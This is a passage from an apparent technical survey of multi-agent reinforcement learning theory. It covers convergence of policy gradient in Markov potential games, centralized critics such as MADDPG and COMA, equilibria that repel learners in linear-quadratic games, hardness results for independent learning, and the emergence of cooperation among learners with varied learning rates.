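$$\Phi_s(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-\Phi_s(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})=V^i_s(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-V^i_s(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}).$$

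Equivalently, each player's value is $\Phi_s$ plus a term that the player's own policy cannot affect.

A game with several states may not be a potential game overall, even if the payoffs in each state form one. In one of Leonardos and colleagues' examples, player A earns 2 per step in one state and player B earns 2 per step in the other. Their actions don't affect these payoffs, so each state is trivially a potential game. But play changes state when their actions differ, and each player wants to be in the state where they earn 2, so they are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state.

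A Markov potential game can also contain states that are not potential games. A state may be zero-sum, for instance, if the next state gives each player the reward the other has just received, scaled up to cancel the discounting. When every state is a potential game, the whole game is a Markov potential game if either the players' actions don't affect the transitions, or the part of each player's reward that the player cannot influence is the same function of the co-players' policies in every state.

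### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The main theorem of Leonardos and colleagues applies to players whose parameters are their action probabilities. The players all update at the same time using their exact policy gradients, and after each step they move back to the nearest valid probabilities.

1. Each player's policy gradient equals the corresponding part of the gradient of $\Phi$, so the players' separate updates add up to gradient ascent on $\Phi$.
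2. The gradient of $\Phi$ changes at a bounded rate. With a small enough learning rate, every update therefore raises $\Phi$ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance the policies move. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, the policies must eventually make a very small move.
3. A very small move means that no player can raise its return much by a small change of policy. With the co-players fixed, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where a policy that small changes cannot improve is optimal. The policies are therefore close to a Nash equilibrium.

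With $n$ players, at most $A$ actions each, $S$ states and rewards between −1 and 1, at least one of the first

$$T=\frac{16\,\gamma\,n\,D^2\,S\,A}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2}$$

joint policies is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone. The mismatch coefficient $D$ measures how much more often near-equilibrium play can visit a state than the start distribution does. It is at least 1.

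For two players, two actions, two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound exceeds a billion updates even if $D=1$. The bound is a worst case, and actual learners may be much faster.

For sampled gradients, Leonardos and colleagues use a REINFORCE estimate with some random exploration. Ding and colleagues improve the convergence rates with an update that adds the averaged action values without weighting them by the share of time spent in each state. Learning is then no longer slow in rarely visited states, and the bound for exact gradients doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states.

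*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) allows objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as matching an expert's behaviour or visiting states evenly. Its convergence rates still require the players' objectives to share a potential.

| Result | Gradients | Updates or samples for a gap of $\epsilon$ | Cost of halving $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos, Ding, Barakat and their colleagues | Exact | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times as many |
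| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times as many |
| Ding and colleagues | Sampled, with linear value estimates | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times as many |
| Barakat and colleagues | Sampled from ordinary play | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times as many |
| Barakat and colleagues | Sampled from a simulator | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times as many |

Exact potentials are rare in practice. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) requires only that the common function match each player's gains to within an error $\alpha$. The players see the state and their own costs. If they hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, their average Nash gap over a run of length $T$ shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. If they update after every step of one continuous run, it shrinks like $T^{-2/15}$, so halving the gap requires a run about 180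 times as long.

However, more training doesn't shrink the terms in Etesami's bounds for the error $\alpha$, for bias in the players' estimates or for how strongly one player's action can change the transitions. But the bounds don't depend on the mismatch coefficient, which can grow with the number of states.

A guarantee about one of the first $T$ policies, or about their average gap, doesn't ensure that the policies converge. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves that they do when every player uses the natural policy gradient with a small constant learning rate. For softmax policies, this method changes each logit in proportion to the averaged advantage, without the factor $\pi^i(a^i\mid s)$ that makes the ordinary gradient so small for rare actions. The theorem gives no convergence rate. In experiments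 on routing and congestion games, natural policy gradient did better than ordinary policy gradient.

These theorems don't guarantee a good equilibrium. A single learner in a Markov decision process has one optimal value, but a potential game can have several equilibria with different values, and Fox and colleagues point out that different starting policies can lead to different equilibria. The algorithm also affects which equilibrium the learners reach. In the stag hunt, small natural-gradient steps lead to stag from about 16% of starting points, compared with 20% for the ordinary softmax gradient.

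Even finding the highest point of the potential would not guarantee the best equilibrium. In the stag hunt, $\phi$ is −2 when both players hunt stag and 0 when both hunt hare. The potential measures what a player gains or loses by switching alone. A player loses 1 by switching when both hunt stag and 3 by switching when both hunt hare, so hare has the higher potential despite its lower payoff.

Shared-reward games don't have this defect, because the team's return is itself a potential function. Learners can still get stuck at a worse local optimum, and their gradient estimates become noisier as the team grows.

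### Noise in large teams

Consider a team of $N$ agents, each choosing between actions 0 and 1 with equal probability. Everyone receives 1 if all of them choose action 1, and otherwise everyone receives 0. Without a baseline, the REINFORCE estimate is zero unless the whole team chooses action 1, so the chance that a single estimate points in the right direction is

$$0.5^N.$$

This is about one in a thousand for ten agents and one in a million for twenty.

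The calculation comes from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Their proposition, as stated, rewards the team for agreeing on either 0 or 1. But at a starting probability of one half, the true gradient under that reward is zero, so no direction is correct. Their proof uses the version given here, which rewards only agreement on action 1.

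When the gradient estimate doesn't point the right way, it is zero, so the update leaves the agents' policies unchanged instead of making them worse. The probability that the combined update points the right way depends on the baseline. If the team's expected reward is used as the baseline, a failed episode pushes each agent very slightly away from the action it took. With an odd number of agents, this raises the probability to slightly more than one half but doesn't make learning easier.

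The ratio of the gradient's mean to its standard deviation is a better measure. Without a baseline it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2^N-1}},$$

and with the baseline it is almost the same. For ten agents the noise is about 32 times as large as the signal, and the team must average roughly 1,000 episodes to make them equal. The variance itself falls as the team grows, as Lowe and colleagues note in their appendix, but the signal falls faster.

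The example is deliberately hard because the agents start out choosing at random and succeed only if all of them choose correctly at the same time. If each of ten agents already chose action 1 with probability 0.9, they would succeed in 35% of episodes.

Noise also grows with team size when agents contribute separately to a shared reward, because each agent is credited or blamed for what the others happened to do. Suppose each agent that chooses action 1 adds 1 to the reward. With one logit per agent, both actions equally likely at the start and a value baseline, each agent's gradient is 0.25 for any team size, but the variance of its estimate is $(N-1)/16$ in a team of $N$ agents. With 101 agents, the standard deviation is 2.5, ten times the gradient.

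### Critics that see every action

If the agents are trained in a simulator, the learning algorithm has access to all their observations and actions, even if each agent must later act on its own observations alone. A critic can use this extra information because it is needed only during training.

Lowe and colleagues' method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), gives each agent such a critic. For policies that randomise, the gradient is

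$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J^i=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid o^i)\;Q^i(\mathbf{o},a^1,\dots,a^N)\big],$$

where $o^i$ is the agent's own observation and $\mathbf{o}$ contains everyone's. MADDPG itself uses policies that do not randomise, and follows the slope of the critic with respect to the agent's own action.

The argument for this critic is that, given the state and all the actions, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on anyone's policy, so old transitions remain valid data. The critic's values can still become outdated because they include rewards from later steps, where the co-players will follow their new policies. When MADDPG updates the critic, it therefore chooses the next actions using recent copies of all the policies, or learned approximations if the policies are unknown.

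In one test, a speaker that could not move saw which of three landmarks was the target and had to guide a listener that didn't know. The listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes when the agents were trained with MADDPG, compared with 17.2% with independent critics and 13.6% with REINFORCE. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the independent learners lacked a consistent learning signal, since a speaker that names the right landmark still gets a low reward if the listener goes the wrong way.

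Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, address this credit problem directly. Their method, COMA, is for teams with a shared reward. It compares what the agent did with what it might have done while everyone else's actions stayed the same:

$$A^i(s,\mathbf{a})=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid o^i)\,Q(s,b,\mathbf{a}^{-i}).$$

The sum is a baseline that depends on the co-players' actions but not on the agent's own, so it adds no bias. In COMA the policy can use the agent's whole history of observations and actions, written here as $o^i$. In the team where each agent's contribution counts separately, the co-players' contributions cancel, and every estimate is 0.25 regardless of team size.

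COMA helps little when every agent in the team must choose action 1. An agent's choice affects the reward only if all the others choose 1, so in a team of ten its counterfactual advantage is nonzero in only one of every 512 episodes. The critic also can't learn the value of success until the team has succeeded during training.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles where each agent controlled one unit and could see only part of the map. With five flying units, COMA won 82% of battles on average, while two versions of independent actor-critic won 57% and 18%. With three marines, the figures were 87%, 56% and 47%. Replacing the counterfactual baseline with an ordinary value baseline, while keeping a critic that took all actions as input, reduced the win rate in all four scenarios.

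The stag hunt shows why a critic with more information doesn't always give less noisy gradients, although these results encouraged the view that it must. Suppose both players hunt stag with probability one half, using one logit each. The true gradient is −0.25, and all four methods in the table give this value on average.

| What multiplies the score | Possible estimates | Variance |
|---|---|---|
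| Payoff | 2, 0, −1.5, −1.5 | 2.06 |
| Payoff minus the player's value | 0.75, −1.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual advantage | 0.25, −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Advantage averaged over the co-player's actions | −0.25 | 0 |

The counterfactual advantage still varies with the co-player's sampled action. A critic that takes only the player's own action as input averages over the co-player's actions, so if it is accurate, it leaves no noise in this example.

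Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result for teams with a shared reward. Once both kinds of critic have converged, they give the same expected gradient, and the critic that sees everything gives at least as much variance. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, bound the excess for exact critics. Without a baseline it is at most

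$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest advantage any agent's action can have and $B_i$ is the greatest length of agent $i$'s score. COMA's baseline removes the factor $n-1$, so the excess no longer has to grow with the team.

Kuba and colleagues also derive the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate. Like the optimal baseline for a single learner, it weights each action's value by the squared length of its score. In an example with one rare but very valuable action, the variance is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with this one.

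Exact critics are a strong assumption. A critic that takes only one agent's action as input has to average over the co-players' actions from limited data while their policies keep changing, so its estimates may be badly out of date. In practice, the choice is between more variance and more bias. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, critics with only local information often did better.

Independent PPO is further evidence that plain learners can compete. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. In independent PPO, each agent uses only local information, while multi-agent PPO adds a critic with joint information. The independent version did well on cooperative benchmarks, including StarCraft, perhaps partly because limiting each agent's updates also slows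 the change in its co-players' decision problems. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that fully independent training performs very well on some tasks despite its weak guarantees.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no clear winner between centralized and decentralized critics across all tasks. It also proves that the common shortcut of using a critic that sees the true state but not the agents' histories can bias the gradient when agents observe only part of the state. Adding the histories removes the bias and often works well, but in theory gives the highest variance.

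### Better critics, same objective

A critic with more information doesn't help a team escape a poor equilibrium if the expected gradient is the same. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, where two agents share a reward and each has three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first action. An agent that chooses it alone gets −30 or 0, depending on which other action its partner takes. Against a partner that chooses at random, the first action is worth

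$$\tfrac13(11-30+0)\approx-6.3,$$

while a safer action has a positive value. A critic that sees both actions quickly learns that the best joint action is worth 11. But each agent's policy gradient still averages over what its partner actually does, so both agents learn to avoid that action. The stag hunters in the table above have the same problem, since all four methods push them towards hare.

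When agents have different rewards, a critic that takes everyone's actions as input still estimates one agent's return. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the counterfactual baseline removes the noise from the co-player's actions, but every gradient estimate still pushes the player towards defection.

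## Linear-quadratic and general Markov games: equilibria that learners miss

Learners in the stag hunt reach an equilibrium, though often the worse one, but in a linear-quadratic game they may move away from an equilibrium even when they start close to it. Linear-quadratic games are a good test because policy gradient provably solves the single-player version.

### Several controllers, one system

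Picture several controllers pushing on the same machine. The state $z_t$ is a list of numbers, such as errors in position and speed, and it evolves as

$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+\sum_i B_iu^i_t.$$

The matrix $A$ describes what the machine does on its own, $u^i_t$ is player $i$'s push, and $B_i$ describes the effect of that push. Player $i$'s policy is a feedback matrix $K_i$, which sets the push to $u^i_t=-K_iz_t$. The player wants to minimise its own cost,

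$$f_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(z_t^\top Q_iz_t+(u^i_t)^\top R_iu^i_t\big)\Big],$$

where $Q_i$ sets the price of errors and $R_i$ the price of pushing. The players share the machine but not the costs. Because they minimise costs, each one follows its gradient downhill.

If the co-players' matrices stay fixed, a player faces the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. Its cost is not a convex function of the feedback matrix, but any policy that stabilises the system and has a zero gradient is optimal. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to prove that the points where every player's gradient is zero are exactly the Nash equilibria, provided the starting states cover every direction. Learners can therefore converge only to a Nash equilibrium, but they may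 not converge.

### An equilibrium that repels learners

A machine with a single number as its state is enough to show the problem. Suppose the number grows by a factor of 2.4 per step if nobody pushes, and two players push against it with gains $k_1$ and $k_2$. The number is then multiplied by $s=2.4-k_1-k_2$ at each step. Each player pays 0.15 times the squared error plus the square of its own push, so from a starting error of 1 its total cost is

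$$f_i=\frac{0.15+k_i^2}{1-s^2}.$$

If both players use a gain of 0.9, each pays 1.5 and neither can do better alone. The Jacobian of the joint update field at this equilibrium is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-7.8&-10.0\\-10.0&-7.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The negative diagonal entries mean that each player would return to 0.9 if the other stayed there. The off-diagonal entries are larger in magnitude, so when player 1 pushes a little harder, player 2's best response is to ease off by about 1.3 times as much, which gives player 1 a reason to push harder still.

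One eigenvalue is −17.8, so a deviation in which both gains rise or fall together dies out quickly. The other is +2.1, so a deviation in which one gain rises and the other falls grows. With small steps of equal size, the player that starts with the larger gain ends up with a gain of 1.90 and a cost of 4.57, while the other ends up with a gain of 0.08 and a cost of 0.19. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but the players' total cost is 4.76 instead of 3.

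The theorem that strict equilibria attract REINFORCE learners doesn't apply here. Although 0.9 is the only best response to 0.9, a small deviation raises a player's cost only at second order, so the player's gradient shrinks as it approaches the equilibrium.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove a general result about equilibria that are strict saddles, where some eigenvalues of the Jacobian have positive real parts and the rest have negative ones. In a small region around such an equilibrium, the starting points from which policy gradient converges to it have zero volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. In the example, these are the points where the two gains are exactly equal. Players who start at random near the saddle therefore miss it with probability one, however small their steps. The result extends to unbiased gradient estimates with shrinking steps, so REINFORCE has the same problem.

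### Random games and limit cycles

To see how often this happens, Mazumdar and colleagues generated random two-player games with a two-dimensional state and a one-dimensional control input for each player. Player 1's input acted on both state variables, and its cost depended mainly on the second. Player 2's cost depended mainly on the first, but in most settings its input acted only on the second. For each setting of the cost and control parameters, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium of each game, and checked the eigenvalues numerically.

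Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids. The share was at least 5% in every setting where player 2 could push only the second number. When the researchers instead varied player 2's effect on the first number between −0.5 and 0.5, they found no such games. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

They then ran policy gradient in two of the games with a repelling equilibrium. In one game the eigenvalues were −10.88, −2.02, 0.06 and 0.21. (The paper lists them with opposite signs because it differentiates the costs.) With a step size of 0.05, a deviation in the fastest-growing direction doubles about every 66 updates. The learners started within 0.25 of the equilibrium, moved away and settled into a limit cycle, repeating the same closed loop.

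Different starting points led to the same loop, whereas in matching pennies the loop depends on the starting point. The average policies in matching pennies are also the equilibrium policies, but here neither the average policies nor the average payoffs matched the equilibrium. Adding a third player to one of these games also produced a cycle.

### Resting points that are not equilibria

Linear-quadratic games at least have no false resting points. In other games with continuous actions, learners can settle where a player would gain by moving, as Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) show in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*. Their examples have two players who each choose one number. One set of values that fits their conditions gives the costs

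$$f_1=\tfrac32x^2+2xy,\qquad f_2=-\tfrac12y^2-2xy.$$

Both gradients vanish at $x=y=0$. Player 2 could lower its cost by moving in either direction, since $f_2(0,y)=-y^2/2$, yet learners with equal step sizes converge to this point from any starting point. If $y$ rises to 0.1, player 1 moves towards $x=-0.067$. At that value of $x$, player 2's gradient has changed sign, so its updates move $y$ back towards zero.

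Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry regard convergence to such points as undesirable, since at least one player would deviate if it weren't following its gradient. In this example, though, deviating would lower player 2's cost only briefly. Once player 1 has fully adjusted to a new value of $y$, player 2's cost is $\tfrac56y^2$, higher than the zero it started with.

The paper also determines which of these failures can occur in each kind of game. The table assumes smooth costs and leaves out equilibria where a player's own cost is flat, such as the one in matching pennies.

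| Game | Can learners settle where a player would gain by moving? | Can a Nash equilibrium repel learners? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | No | Yes |
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| General-sum | Yes | Yes |

In one two-player general-sum game, gradient learners follow the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a self-sustaining cycle. In another with three players, they follow the Lorenz system, the classic example of chaos.

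### Does noise restore convergence?

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, prove a positive result for a different version of the game. Play lasts a fixed number of rounds $T$, random noise disturbs the state in every round, and each player learns a separate feedback matrix for each round. All players use the natural policy gradient, which here means dividing the gradient by the covariance of the state. If the equilibrium is unique and the step size is small enough, the players converge to it exponentially fast when

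$$\frac{\sigma^5}{\|\Sigma^*\|}>\frac{20\,(N-1)^2\,T^2d\,\beta^4\,(C+\psi)^4}{\sigma_Q^2\,\sigma_R^2}\left(\frac{\bar\rho^{\,2T}-1}{\bar\rho^{\,2}-1}\right)^2.$$

On the left, $\sigma$ is the smallest variance of the noise or the starting state in any direction, and $\Sigma^*$ is the state's covariance at equilibrium, summed over the rounds. On the right, $N$ is the number of players, $d$ the number of state variables, $\beta$ the strength of the strongest player's push, and $C$ the highest equilibrium cost of any player. The quantity $\psi$ is the most that any player's initial policy would add to its cost if the others played their equilibrium policies. The numbers $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_R$ are the smallest weights on errors and pushes in the players' costs, and $\bar\rho > 1$ bounds the state's growth per round.

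Hambly and colleagues interpret the condition as a minimum level of noise, which helps learners find the right direction and escape traps. But noise seems to play a more limited role in the formula. Doubling all the variances multiplies both sides by 16, so more noise of the same kind doesn't help. The condition depends instead on the noise reaching every direction of the state and on the players affecting the machine only weakly. With exact gradients, the natural-gradient update doesn't contain the noise, so learners would follow the same path without it. Noise does matter for the ordinary gradient, which vanishes in directions that the state never visits.

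The separate matrices for each round probably matter more. A player's best matrix for the last round doesn't depend on anyone's earlier matrices, so the learners can settle that round first and then work backwards. They can't do this in Mazumdar and colleagues' games, where each player uses a single matrix for all rounds. Hambly and colleagues also note that those games may have more than one equilibrium. Learners who avoid one equilibrium may then reach another, as in the one-number example, so the 25% figure is not the share of games in which learners never settle.

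The condition is strict, and a two-player example that meets it lasts only two rounds, with a push of size 1 moving the state by only about 0.05. Large groups can meet the condition more easily because its right side shrinks like $1/N^2$ if each player's influence shrinks like $1/N$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and learners in the paper's experiments also converged with less noise than it requires. The paper also proves that the ordinary policy gradient converges under stricter conditions.

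Restricting the form of the policies is another way to get convergence. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies independent policy gradient in continuous time. Its convergence proof relies on splitting each player's policy into two parts that contribute separately to the player's cost.

### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Many learning rules besides policy gradient also fail to reach equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current policies and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs, as in independent policy gradient. They prove that no smooth uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with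 a single equilibrium.

One of their proofs uses a game with three players and two actions each. Each player earns 1 if its action differs from the next player's and 0 otherwise, with player 1 following player 3. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that one way of differing from player 1 pays a little more than the other. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must now play its first action with some other probability $y$. The equilibrium moves to $(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.
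2. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest at this new equilibrium. Since player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, player 1 must also be at rest at $(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in the original game.
3. This is true for every $y$ near one half. Near the original equilibrium, a change in player 1's own policy therefore has no effect on its update, so the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. By the same argument, so are the other two.
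4. The diagonal entries add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, which is therefore zero. The eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts, as the proof requires of an equilibrium that attracts learners.

The theorem is consistent with WoLF's success in two-action games because WoLF is not uncoupled. It compares a player's policy with that player's equilibrium policy, which depends on the co-player's payoffs.

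Uncoupled rules can also converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that a player who knows the family knows something about the others' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for instance, a player can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own.

The theorem covers only rules without randomness that respond to the current policies. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find a deterministic equilibrium of a one-shot game whenever one exists. These players search by trial and error, without following a gradient.

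### A weaker goal: coarse correlated equilibrium

Uncoupled rules can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium in every one-shot game. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $P$ over joint policies from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. For every player $i$ and every policy $\tilde\pi^i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[J^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[J^i(\pi)\big].$$

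Suppose two stag hunters flip a shared coin to decide whether both hunt stag or both hunt hare. Each earns 3.5 on average. If one of them ignored the coin, it would earn 2 by always hunting stag or 3 by always hunting hare, so the coin flip is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices are not independent. Even under this weaker definition, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a player that sometimes cooperates would gain by always defecting.

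If every player's average regret is at most $\epsilon$, then picking a past episode at random and playing its policies is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\epsilon$. In one-shot games, simple independent rules make average regret shrink like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that no efficient method does the same for every Markov game. They measure a player's regret against the best fixed policy for whole episodes, including policies that react to everything the player has seen. This standard is stronger than D'Andrea and Light's, which considers one state at a time, so the two results are compatible.

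The proof constructs a Markov game in which the players repeat a one-shot game in every round of an episode. Suppose an algorithm produces a list of policies, one set per episode, that leaves every player with little regret. A deviating player could watch its co-player's first few moves, infer which policy on the list is in use, and respond well for the rest of the episode. If the list is not too long, this deviation increases the player's reward unless the policies already contain a near-equilibrium of the one-shot game. An efficient algorithm for producing such lists would therefore also efficiently find approximate Nash equilibria of any two-player one-shot game.

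Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do that, an assumption written PPAD ≠ P. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret for both players in every two-player Markov game if their policies depend only on the current state. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that depend on the history, with three players and a slightly stronger assumption. Even without such an assumption, if the players don't know the game, any method needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players.

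These limits apply even if one central program knows the whole game and chooses all the policies. The difficulty comes from requiring the players to randomise independently in each episode. If the players share a source of random numbers, efficient algorithms can compute coarse correlated equilibria of Markov games. One of them, V-learning, lets the players learn independently and uses the shared randomness only at the end, to pick which of the past policies to play.

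### Discounted games

Yorulmaz and colleagues extend the hardness result to discounted games. They use a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that solving a standard problem in that class takes time exponential in the input size. Under this assumption, they prove that for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time independent learning method can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in every game if the allowed error shrinks as a certain inverse power of the game's size.

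They also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. Each player sees only its own feedback, and its learning rate depends on the step of the episode. Policies for early steps change slowly and policies for late steps change quickly, so that the early policies don't keep changing which situations come up later. For episodes of $H$ steps, the error after $T$ episodes shrinks like

$$T^{-3/(3H+1)}.$$

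Halving the error takes about 5 times as many episodes when $H=2$, but almost 1,300 times as many when $H=10$. Discounting limits this growth, because steps far in the future hardly affect the return and the algorithm can ignore them. The number of steps that matter grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for a target error $\epsilon$, so the number of episodes grows roughly like $1/\epsilon$ raised to a multiple of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. This growth is quasi-polynomial, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

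This improvement is more theoretical than practical. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a target error of 0.1, the algorithm must consider 51 steps, and its guarantee requires more than $10^{66}$ episodes. This version assumes that players learn the exact value of every action after each episode. If they see only the states, their own actions and their own costs, the algorithm needs even more episodes, and play must reach every state with at least some minimum probability.

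### Worst cases and typical games

A hardness theorem for all Markov games is weak evidence that a particular game is hard. The proofs build games around the hardest one-shot games, and a learner in traffic or a small team task may never face anything similar. Zero-sum games and potential games are large families with much better guarantees. But the theorems rule out a general proof that independent learning is efficient, so a proof of efficiency has to assume something about the game or let the players share information.

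The theorems concern the time needed to reach an equilibrium. They don't show that REINFORCE cycles or reaches a bad outcome in a typical game. Even a fast learner can reach a poor equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

Yorulmaz and colleagues tested their algorithm on four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game. They ran the version in which each player uses only its own observations 20 times per game, for 500,000 episodes each, far fewer than the guarantee requires. On average, the largest gain any player could get by switching to a fixed policy fell in all four games. But every state in these games comes up in at least 5% of episodes whatever the players do, which makes learning easier. Mazumdar and colleagues' random games are also small, with only two state variables and four learned parameters, yet in some settings a quarter of them had an equilibrium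 that policy gradient avoids.

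## Large populations: selfish learners that reach cooperation

The gradient learners that came to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma each had a single co-player. In a large population, equally selfish updates can lead to cooperation.

### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with reactive strategies. At every step, each agent computes the exact gradient of its average payoff against the whole population, itself included, then all agents update at once. The benefit of cooperation is $b=1$ and the cost is $c=1/2$, so cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only against co-players whose reciprocity exceeds one half. Strategies start uniformly random, and all probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999.

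If every agent has a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population ends up defecting. If the rates are instead spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population approaches generous tit-for-tat. Two agents playing that strategy earn 0.499 each per round, out of a possible 0.4995.

At first, both populations become less cooperative in the same way. Most random co-players don't reciprocate enough to reward cooperation, so agents lower both $p$ (the probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated) and $q$ (the probability of cooperating after it defected). In this phase, $p$ falls at between half and twice the rate of $q$.

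Slow learners benefit from doing most of their adapting after the fast learners have started defecting. An agent uses $p$ only after its co-player has cooperated, which is rare by then. In a population of pure defectors, $q$ falls 999 times as fast as $p$. An agent with a learning rate of 0.01 would need about 200 steps to bring $q$ from its maximum to its minimum, and in that time its $p$ would fall by only about 0.001. Slow learners that began with a high $p$ can therefore stop forgiving defection and still return cooperation.

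Eventually every agent has the lowest possible $q$. Learning is then slow because cooperation happens mostly by accident. The population with equal rates reaches this stage with a higher average $p$ than the other population but a lower maximum $p$, and the maximum matters more.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates at this point. The varied population still reached cooperation when they gave it low, equal rates, and the equal-rate population still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates. Unequal rates therefore help early on, by preserving reciprocal strategies that were already present.

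We can estimate how many reciprocal agents it takes to win over the defectors. For an agent that always defects, the gradient in $p$ is proportional to the average over its co-players of

$$(b\,r-c)(1+r),$$

where $r$ is the co-player's reciprocity. The factor $1+r$ appears because a more reciprocal co-player cooperates more often, which gives the agent more occasions to use $p$. A defector contributes −1/2 to the average and a tit-for-tat player about +1. If these were the only two types, defectors would start learning to return cooperation once more than a third of the population played tit-for-tat.

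Agents that already reciprocate learn to cooperate more readily. Co-players with reciprocity 0.9 have 28 times as much weight in the gradient of a similar agent as in that of a defector. In the simulation, some agents near tit-for-tat began to forgive defections before any defector's policy had changed. By step 5,800 every agent had reached the maximum $p$, and the average $q$ was 0.41.

### What is proved, and what noise does

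Two theorems apply to the stage at which no agent forgives, for any mix of learning rates. The first is that every agent converges to tit-for-tat if the average above is positive and $q$ stays at its minimum. The assumption about $q$ is an idealisation, because $q$ starts to rise before the agents reach tit-for-tat.

The second theorem gives a condition that guarantees universal defection without any such restriction. The condition is so strict that one tit-for-tat player among 2,500 agents would violate it. The equal-rate population met this condition by step 1,900, so from then on it was certain to end in defection. The varied population did not meet the condition for tit-for-tat before its agents began to forgive, so the evidence for its cooperation comes from simulation.

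Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that if all agents have the maximum $p$, generous tit-for-tat is the only distribution of strategies in which no agent has a reason to change its $q$. As an earlier section explained, a small increase in forgiveness from this point can destroy cooperation if all agents learn at the same rate, but populations with varied rates recover. In 500 simulations with 250 agents each, the researchers shifted the strategies of a random share of the agents by random amounts. Every agent in the varied populations returned to the maximum $p$, while no agent in the equal-rate populations did.

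Recovery and convergence can be very slow. When the main run ended after 25,000 steps, one agent was still exploiting the others' forgiveness. The researchers continued with a weighted sample of 125 agents that learned 100 times as fast, and after ten billion more updates the exploiter's strategy was close to generous tit-for-tat.

Cooperation also depends on the payoffs and the size of the population. At some intermediate ratios of benefit to cost, agents cooperate only if their learning rates vary enough, and at some lower ratios no amount of variation is enough. With 10 agents, the outcome often depends on chance, but with 1,000 it is nearly predictable from the payoffs and the spread of learning rates.

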